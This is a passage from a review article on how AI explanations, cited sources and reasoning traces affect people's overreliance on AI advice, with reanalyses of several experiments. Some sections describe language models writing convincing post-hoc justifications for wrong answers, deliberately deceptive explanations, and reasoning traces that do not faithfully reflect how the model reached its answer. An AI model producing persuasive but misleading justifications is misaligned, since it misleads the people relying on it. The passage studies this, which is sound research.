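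Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. People could therefore check the AI's answer by following the path instead of searching the maze.

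The first experiment compared suggestions with and without the highlighted path, in mazes of three sizes. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The path made no clear difference in easy mazes, as the account predicts. In hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance (estimated effect 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) and made people more accurate. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes, but the estimate there (0.92, interval −0.31 to 2.08) was too uncertain to support that prediction.

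They then replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the line, and no different than with no explanation. In an exploratory experiment, the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

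People also overrelied less when each right answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance in hard mazes. In the last experiment, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for the highlighted path than for written directions.

These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it proves the answer is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Highlighted words in a review show only what influenced the classifier, so a person who agrees that those words matter may still have to read the whole review to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual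 predictions and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead. In terms of their account, time pressure had made checking more burdensome.

### Making people think before they accept

The competing account, which underlies the claims about empty explanations, is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence and rarely examine it. Buçinca and colleagues start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast thinking that relies on mental shortcuts from slow thinking that takes effort. They propose that people form a general idea of when to follow an AI and then apply it without studying each recommendation.

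If this is right, a better explanation may not help unless something makes people think about it. Medical researchers had tried to prompt careful thinking with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, an approach called cognitive forcing. The 2021 experiment applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. It explained each replacement it suggested by estimating how much the swap would cut the carbohydrates and how similar the new ingredient would taste.

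Two conditions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. In the three cognitive forcing conditions, participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Another condition had no AI. Each participant tried two designs.

| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
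|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Participant chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

For this choice, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points (p = 0.003). For the full decision, which also included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. People with no AI still did best on the cases where the AI was wrong. Adding the confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference.

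Overall accuracy did not improve either. People picked the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time with immediate explanations and 57% with cognitive forcing. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these averages imply that people followed about 72% of its right suggestions with immediate explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they also became less willing to accept any suggestion. Because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, a small loss of accuracy when the AI was right nearly cancelled a larger gain when it was wrong.

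The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. Their overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other participants it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

The experiment had no condition that gave a suggestion without an explanation, so it cannot show that cognitive forcing made people use the explanations better. Someone who waits 30 seconds may have worked out the answer from the photograph instead. The cost-benefit account can also explain the result. A person who has already chosen an ingredient saves no effort by copying the AI, and a delay makes relying on it slower. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing either makes the task harder or makes relying on the AI more burdensome. Because the account can explain the result in either way, the result gives it little support.

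### What each account predicts

The two accounts differ most clearly when an explanation is hard to check. If people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, they should accept more wrong advice. If they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should behave as if they had no explanation.

| Finding | Superficial processing | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers on beer reviews and the LSAT | Predicts it | Predicts no change |
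| Explanations helped people reject wrong answers on book reviews | Predicts the opposite | Predicts little change, as the task was easy |
| Bars kept people closer to inaccurate scores for job applicants | Predicts it, but also predicts an effect on accurate scores | Predicts little change, as checking meant reading the CV |
| Similar plates exposed more errors than ingredient lists | Does not predict it | Predicts it only if the plates were easier to check |
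| Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes | Predicts the opposite | Predicts it |
| Written directions had no effect in mazes | Predicts more overreliance | Predicts it |
| Higher pay reduced overreliance | Allows for it, as motivated people think harder | Predicts it |
| Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance | Predicts it | Can explain it afterwards |

Alufaisan and colleagues' null result does not support either account, because the experiment could have missed a small rise in acceptance. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, random highlighting raised agreement, which supports superficial processing because random highlights do not make checking easier.

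Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations did not help in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because the reviews were too easy and the LSAT arguments too complicated. That would explain why overreliance did not fall, but it does not account for the increase.

The cost-benefit account can explain a rise if explanations also change how accurate people think the AI is. In the hard problem with a clear explanation, checking was worth 8.5 and relying was worth 8. Suppose the explanation makes checking easier but also makes the AI look more competent, which raises the person's estimate of *p* from 0.8 to 0.95. Relying then seems to be worth 9.5 and checking only 9.25, so the person accepts the advice without checking it.

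The maze experiments left little chance for this second effect to appear. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to keep differences in trust from influencing the results, so they gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions", told people they could reject them, and did not state its accuracy. Participants had also practised with the AI and seen some of its mistakes. A commercial product that presents its AI as an expert would give people more reason to skip the check.

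## Justifications written by language models

Explanations of a classifier's prediction are mostly visual, such as highlighted words or a row of bars. A language model writes a paragraph justifying its answer, usually without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, noticed that ChatGPT's replies to factual questions generally gave an answer followed by supporting details. They think this pattern comes from training on people's preferences, since people tend to favour longer and more detailed replies.

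A written explanation may reveal less about a mistake than a display does. A display comes from the case itself, so a wrong prediction may produce an odd one, as when a simulated AI matched churros with sweet potato fries. A language model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong answer. Its argument may also be post-hoc, meaning written to support an answer the model already had. Bansal and colleagues wrote similar arguments for wrong LSAT answers.

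If readers can't check the facts, they can only go by how convincing the explanation is. That helps them only if explanations of wrong answers are less convincing. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation should change the odds that the answer is right as follows:

odds after reading = odds before × P(convincing | right answer) / P(convincing | wrong answer)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If its explanations are convincing for 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 8 to 1. If they are convincing for 90% of both, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a convincing explanation gives no reason to trust the answer more.

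Many people also believe that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine thought this was at least partly true of its explanations. Some participants who knew more about the technology firmly disagreed. One said ChatGPT gives answers that only look like explanations, because that is what people find useful.

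### The same question with a right or wrong justification

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people checked whether claims were true using ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved by a search. Those who read the explanations worked faster than those who read the passages and were about as accurate, but they tended to believe the explanations that were wrong. Each condition had only 16 people.

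Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions and, for each one, saw a reply from a fictional language model called Theta. The reply was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once, on a randomly chosen question. Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants did not know this and got no feedback.

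The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT (GPT-4o) why a given answer was correct. They did this for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, so both explanations came from the same model and had the same length limit and structure. They made only minor edits. For the replies without an explanation, they kept the first sentence and deleted the rest. Each reply with sources had three links, which came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

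The table gives the agreement rates. The other columns are calculated from them, with sensitivity and criterion as defined earlier.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
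| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted people to need Theta's help, so they gave 32 questions to 50 people in a pilot and kept the 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Most people would have picked the wrong answer to these questions without Theta, and a wrong reply from Theta confirmed their guess. The experiment had no group without AI and did not record people's answers before they saw Theta's, so the rates do not show how many people changed their minds.

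An explanation raised agreement by 11 points when the answer was right (p = 0.002) and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The 4.6-point rise is uncertain. Kim and colleagues report no separate test of it, and a rough calculation that treats all answers as independent gives it a standard error of about 3 points. In a second comparison, among replies with sources, an explanation added 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Averaged over both comparisons, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, so they mostly made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

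People also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51, so how convincing an explanation seemed didn't help people tell whether Theta was right. Yet explanations raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 when Theta was wrong.

People were also less likely to ask a follow-up question when the answer came with an explanation. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one. More questions might not have helped much. In the earlier study with ChatGPT, participants returned to the same tasks and tried prompts such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases.

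### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues reread the explanations and found that three of the 12 for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with the contradictory replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the nine consistent ones (p = 0.002).

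This is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers planned the analysis in advance, but they did not create the contradictions or randomly assign them to questions. They therefore compared three questions with nine others, which may have differed in many other ways. For example, people may have known more about Brazil's population than about the other topics. The contradictions also revealed the right answer, so agreement may not fall in the same way when a contradiction doesn't reveal it. Seven in ten people still agreed, even though the researchers considered the contradictions easy to notice.

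In a preregistered experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), 589 people judged whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes labelled them wrongly. Wrong labels strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more when they came with an explanation written to deceive. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but people found them less credible when the logic was invalid. So in both experiments, visible faults in the reasoning reduced the effect of a wrong explanation, though neither experiment shows that people can find the faults when a wrong explanation is well made.

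Readers see the same kind of explanation whether a model was instructed to deceive them or made an ordinary mistake. Kim and colleagues also told a model to defend the wrong answer, and they thought the result resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they just asked it the question.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment on classification tasks that varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. None of the versions meaningfully changed people's accuracy compared with showing them the AI's prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. As on the LSAT questions, opposite effects on right and wrong advice may have cancelled out.

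### Written reasoning and highlighting compared

The studies so far compare giving an explanation with giving none, so they can't show whether prose has a different effect from a display. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a task from education. Ninety-five people, 47 of them trained tutors, read what tutors had said to pupils and judged whether it was effective praise, which credits a pupil's effort on something specific. "Good job" alone does not count. GPT-4 also gave a verdict, which was right in 80% of the cases shown.

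Each participant worked through 20 cases in each of five conditions: no AI, the AI's verdict alone, the verdict with a written reason, the verdict with highlighting on the passages that met the standard, and the verdict with both. The same model produced the reasons and the highlighting. Written reasons increased overreliance and reduced underreliance (p = 0.004 for each), while highlighting had no significant effect on either.

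The published rates include mistakes that people would have made alone. The table below combines the tutors and the others, and its last two columns correct for those mistakes using Berger and colleagues' method.

| Condition | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Estimated acceptance of wrong advice | Estimated acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | – | – |
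| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 38% | 28% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 42% | 37% |
| Verdict and written reason | 77% | 14% | 52% | 43% |
| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 78% | 12% | 53% | 49% |

By this estimate, a written reason raised acceptance by about 14 points for wrong advice and 15 for right advice, so it made people more willing to accept advice almost regardless of whether it was right. Because right advice was four times as common, this might have improved overall accuracy, but accuracy rose only from 72% to 74%, a change that was not statistically significant. People also took longer when they had a written reason to read, spending about 11 seconds on a case compared with about 6 seconds for the verdict alone.

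Highlighting may have had less effect partly because of the kind of errors the AI made. In three of the four wrong verdicts in each condition, GPT-4 judged effective praise to be ineffective. The highlighting marked only passages that met the standard, so it probably marked little in those cases, while a written reason could still state what was supposedly missing. The individual rates are also coarse because each person saw only four wrong verdicts in each condition.

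The tutors followed the AI less than the other participants did, whether it was right or wrong, and were less accurate overall. They were no better than the others at the task without AI, so the result is only weak evidence of how real experts would respond to the AI's advice.

### Diagnosing skin lesions

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes an experiment with doctors and lay people. Compared with working without the AI, lay people's accuracy reportedly fell by 21.1 percentage points when a language model explained the AI's wrong advice, and by 14.6 points when the wrong advice came without an explanation. The same figures appear in an earlier preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

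The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A classifier gave its prediction and confidence for each photograph, and was right on ten of the 12. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

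| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when it was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped people most when the classifier was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm with a written explanation than with the prediction and confidence alone, by an adjusted estimate of 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), which was barely statistically significant. People with written explanations improved most overall because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong, but the differences in overall performance between the formats were not significant.

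Xu and colleagues found few invented symptoms in GPT-4V's explanations. The most common fault was applying a real medical criterion to a faint or unclear feature. For example, irregular shape is a recognised sign of melanoma, and when the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that its two halves did not match. A lay person could see some asymmetry in the photograph and think they had confirmed the diagnosis. Unlike tracing a path through a maze, this kind of checking makes a wrong answer more convincing, because the features are present but do not settle the question.

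Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. Lay people who got correct advice benefited more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps (by 12 points) or poor sets of similar images (by 9 points). MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the university's account of the study, makes the stronger claim that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

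Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it write more confidently, so some of the effect may come from the confident wording rather than the reasons it gave.

A second study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But a physician whose diagnosis is already wrong loses no accuracy by switching to another wrong one, so this measure could detect little overreliance.

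More of the 320 medical students who did the same task than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that training makes people less deferential. The timing of the advice also mattered, at least descriptively. When physicians saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, written explanations raised the share who showed this pattern by 19 points, more than any other format did.

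Physicians gained less from written explanations (17.7 points) than from the prediction alone (25.8 points), though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, explanations moved lay people's confidence further from their accuracy.

### Rejecting proposals for a reason

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), written for business readers, describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened real entries to a social innovation competition. According to Wright, written explanations led the evaluators to reject promising proposals that an expert panel would have kept. The number of evaluators and the competition, run by MIT Solve, show that this is an experiment Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues have described in several versions since 2024.

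Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 proposals on health equity should advance to the next round. GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail for each proposal. Evaluators worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written reason. The criteria included matters of fact, which the researchers call objective, and matters of opinion, which they call subjective.

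An early version of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025; first issued in 2024) reported that evaluators with AI help were 9 points more likely to reject a proposal. Giving reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on objective criteria. When it recommended a fail on subjective criteria, both experts and volunteers followed it 12 points more often if it gave a reason. So reasons had the most influence where evaluators had no facts to check them against.

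Mouse tracking showed that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, people who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, especially when it came with a reason. Studying the advice may have led people to question it, but people who already disagreed may also have looked harder for grounds to override it.

The researchers' conclusions changed between versions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same experiment, reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no AI, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version that Wright quotes, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because people followed too many of the recommendations to reject. In all three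 accounts, reasons made evaluators more likely to follow certain recommendations to reject. It is less clear whether reasons made decisions worse overall, and the answer depends on treating the expert panel's judgment as correct.

The reasons may hardly have changed how often evaluators agreed with GPT-4 overall. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, puts agreement at 54% for evaluators who never saw GPT-4's advice and at roughly 75% for both groups who did. If that is right, the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

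A language model can find something wrong with almost any early proposal, and a single fault may seem enough to justify rejecting it. Later rounds can still remove a weak proposal that passes the first round, but a good one rejected there gets no further review.

### When cited sources help

An explanation that cites its sources gives readers something to check besides the argument. In the experiment with Theta, adding links to a bare answer lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), though the rise for right answers alone could be due to chance. Unlike an explanation, the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and hardly changed how readily they accepted answers overall. When the reply already had an explanation,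 adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers less, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and that participants clicked in only 26% of the cases with sources. They clicked slightly less often when the reply also contained an explanation (about 24% compared with 28%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. They may have felt that the explanation had already answered their question.

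| When Theta's answer was wrong | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No sources shown | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 24.2% |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did best, but they chose to open it, so they may have been more careful or more doubtful from the start. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Even among them, 63% gave the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate. Many evidently missed the relevant fact or did not trust it over the reply.

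A link can make a reply look more trustworthy even to people who don't click it. Some participants wrote that sources made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. When Theta's answer was wrong, links made participants less likely to accept it but, on average, more confident in their final answer. For replies without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

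The benefit depends on good sources. The sources in the experiment were all real and relevant, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support, and ChatGPT invented references. They expect that bad sources would not help and might do harm by making a wrong answer more credible, but their experiment did not test this.

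Readers might judge answers better if the system told them directly what its answer is based on. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model finds documents and then writes its answer from them. Participants saw two replies to the same question, one better than the other, and chose which they trusted more. They then chose again after the researchers added truthful information about each reply. For example, a good reply might come with the passages it drew on, and a weaker one with a notice that its claims couldn't be traced to a source or that it covered only one aspect of the topic.

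Of 300 comparisons, people trusted the better reply more in 84 without this information and in 165 with it. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse reply to the better one. The largest shift came from linking each statement to its source, and the smallest from pointing out what a reply had left out, but the questions also differed between these conditions.

Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the comparisons. The study measured stated trust, and participants didn't have to act on either reply. The notices were blunt enough that participants could respond to them without opening a source, which avoids the problem of low click rates but makes the test fairly easy. Some participants ignored the information on matters of opinion, and others preferred the weaker reply because it was clearer or gave practical examples.

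A notice of this kind has a practical advantage over a warning that an answer is wrong, because the system can issue it without checking whether the answer is right. It only has to check whether it used any documents to write the answer.

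## Reasoning shown alongside the answer

Many language models now write out long working, which researchers call a reasoning trace, before they answer, and many chatbots display some of it. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, such as those in the experiment with Theta, a trace comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might seem a better guide to where the answer came from and what went wrong.

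Users often don't see the reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to display a summary instead. Users may not be able to tell whether they are reading a full trace, a summary or a post-hoc explanation.

### Why a trace may not show how the model reached its answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if its steps match the reasoning the model used. They can't easily observe that reasoning, so they look for inconsistencies. For example, a model may change its answer because of a hint in the question and then give other reasons for the new answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that traces from models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than those from other models, but not entirely faithful.

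Even when a reasoning trace influences the answer, readers may misunderstand how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from traces and had the model write the next step again. They then showed 80 people the original traces and asked which of four earlier sentences had changed a later sentence when deleted. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was still correct only about 40% of the time.

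In one of these traces, the later sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres long. It depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although readers might expect it to depend on the one that first gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next step differently. This test therefore measures what steers the model from one sentence to the next, and deleting a sentence may change the next one without changing the final answer. A reader who misjudges these influences can still check the arithmetic.

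### Exam problems with right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't work out themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

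The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw another model's summary of the trace. The other two groups saw arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

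false trust = wrong answers judged right / all answers judged right

| What people saw | Answers judged right | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

They conclude that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They also write that both increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

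False trust is a poor measure of overreliance because it also depends on how many right answers people accept. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and R and W are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then

false trust = (1 − p)W / [pR + (1 − p)W]

False trust falls if people accept more right answers and just as many wrong ones, even though they are no better at rejecting errors. It also falls when the AI is right more often. With the acceptance rates of the group that saw only answers, false trust would be about 9% if the AI were right 90% of the time.

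The acceptance rates themselves are more informative. The last two columns below are calculated from them, with sensitivity and criterion as defined earlier.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
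| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for accuracy and recall (R, the acceptance rate for right answers). Because half of the answers were right, the acceptance rate for wrong answers (W) is R + 1 − 2 × accuracy. The resulting rates follow the same pattern, with people accepting about 53% of wrong answers with the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 58% with a supporting explanation and 47% with arguments for and against.

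Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The supporting explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. Both increased acceptance, as Palod and colleagues say, but mostly or entirely for right answers, which doesn't fit the claim that the increase came regardless of correctness.

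But the samples are too small to rule that claim out. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the answer-only group runs from 44% to 64%. In a rough calculation that treats all judgments as independent, the 15-point rise for right answers has a standard error of about 7 points. The trace's effect was also about 15 points larger for right answers than for wrong ones, with a standard error of about 10 points.

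Participants also rated whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the supporting explanations and 56.5% of the traces, although the model that wrote the supporting explanations had not produced the answers. The ratings were a poor guide to correctness. The published breakdown implies that the AI was right in about 51% of the cases where people found a supporting explanation helpful and 47% of those where they did not. For traces the figures were 55% and 44%, so an unhelpful rating was weak evidence that the answer was wrong. But people gave these ratings after judging the answer, and some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

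In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from traces when they compared full traces and summaries with answers alone. Summaries raised trust and enjoyment but did not improve performance. Participants performed worse with full traces from an open-weight model than with the answer alone. In every condition, participants substantially overestimated how well they had done.

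### Arguments for and against an answer

Arguments on both sides had a different effect from a supporting explanation. Compared with the answer alone, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 7. Overall acceptance stayed at 57.3%, much as in the invented example where an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

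People who saw the trace were just as accurate as those who saw the two-sided format, so the table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' claim that only the two-sided format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided format did have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters more when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

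The clearest evidence that arguments on both sides help comes from comparing them with explanations that only supported the AI's answer. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with arguments on both sides (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). A simpler comparison of the two percentages was not statistically significant. In the same regression, people were more accurate with arguments on both sides than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but there was no significant difference in how often they accepted wrong answers (p = 0.16).

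The format could work by letting people compare how specific the arguments are. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result. If the answer had been wrong, the AI might have found the actual mistake. A reader who couldn't solve the integral might still notice whether an objection was specific.

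Two-sided explanations had mixed results in earlier experiments. They did not significantly improve accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. However, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw evidence for and against a claim.

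Arguments against an answer can also lead people to reject a right one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. The ratings shifted when people read a model's arguments for an answer, against it, or both, even though people should be able to judge such everyday matters for themselves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted somewhat fewer right answers when shown arguments on both sides than when shown a trace or a supporting explanation.

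### Finding errors in the reasoning

Showing an AI's reasoning helps people check its answer only if they notice errors in the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset the situations came from.

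The researchers had GPT-4V write reasoning without known errors, then left some of it intact and introduced one of three kinds of error into the rest. An omission removed an important step, a contradiction made one step conflict with another, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

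| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People reported an error in about two thirds of the texts with contradictions or hallucinations, but in only 39.4% of those with omissions. Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, but a reader has to work out that a step is missing. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers filled in the missing step themselves because it seemed too obvious to state, and so may not have considered its omission an error. Omissions were also the most common fault in reasoning that the researchers collected from six models, so people may be least likely to notice the type of error they encounter most often.

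People also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the reasoning was intact, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's label, and 27% did if it didn't. Some of the 27% may have been right, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict may well have a flaw that the researchers missed, and moral questions don't always have a clear right answer. But the difference suggests that people look harder for errors, or are more willing to report them, when they dislike the conclusion.

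Layout can make errors easier to find, but more structure does not always help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time in ordinary text and 85.2% in an interactive graph. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong had 50 people compare six formats. People located 95.5% of planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% when the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, even though they liked that format best overall.

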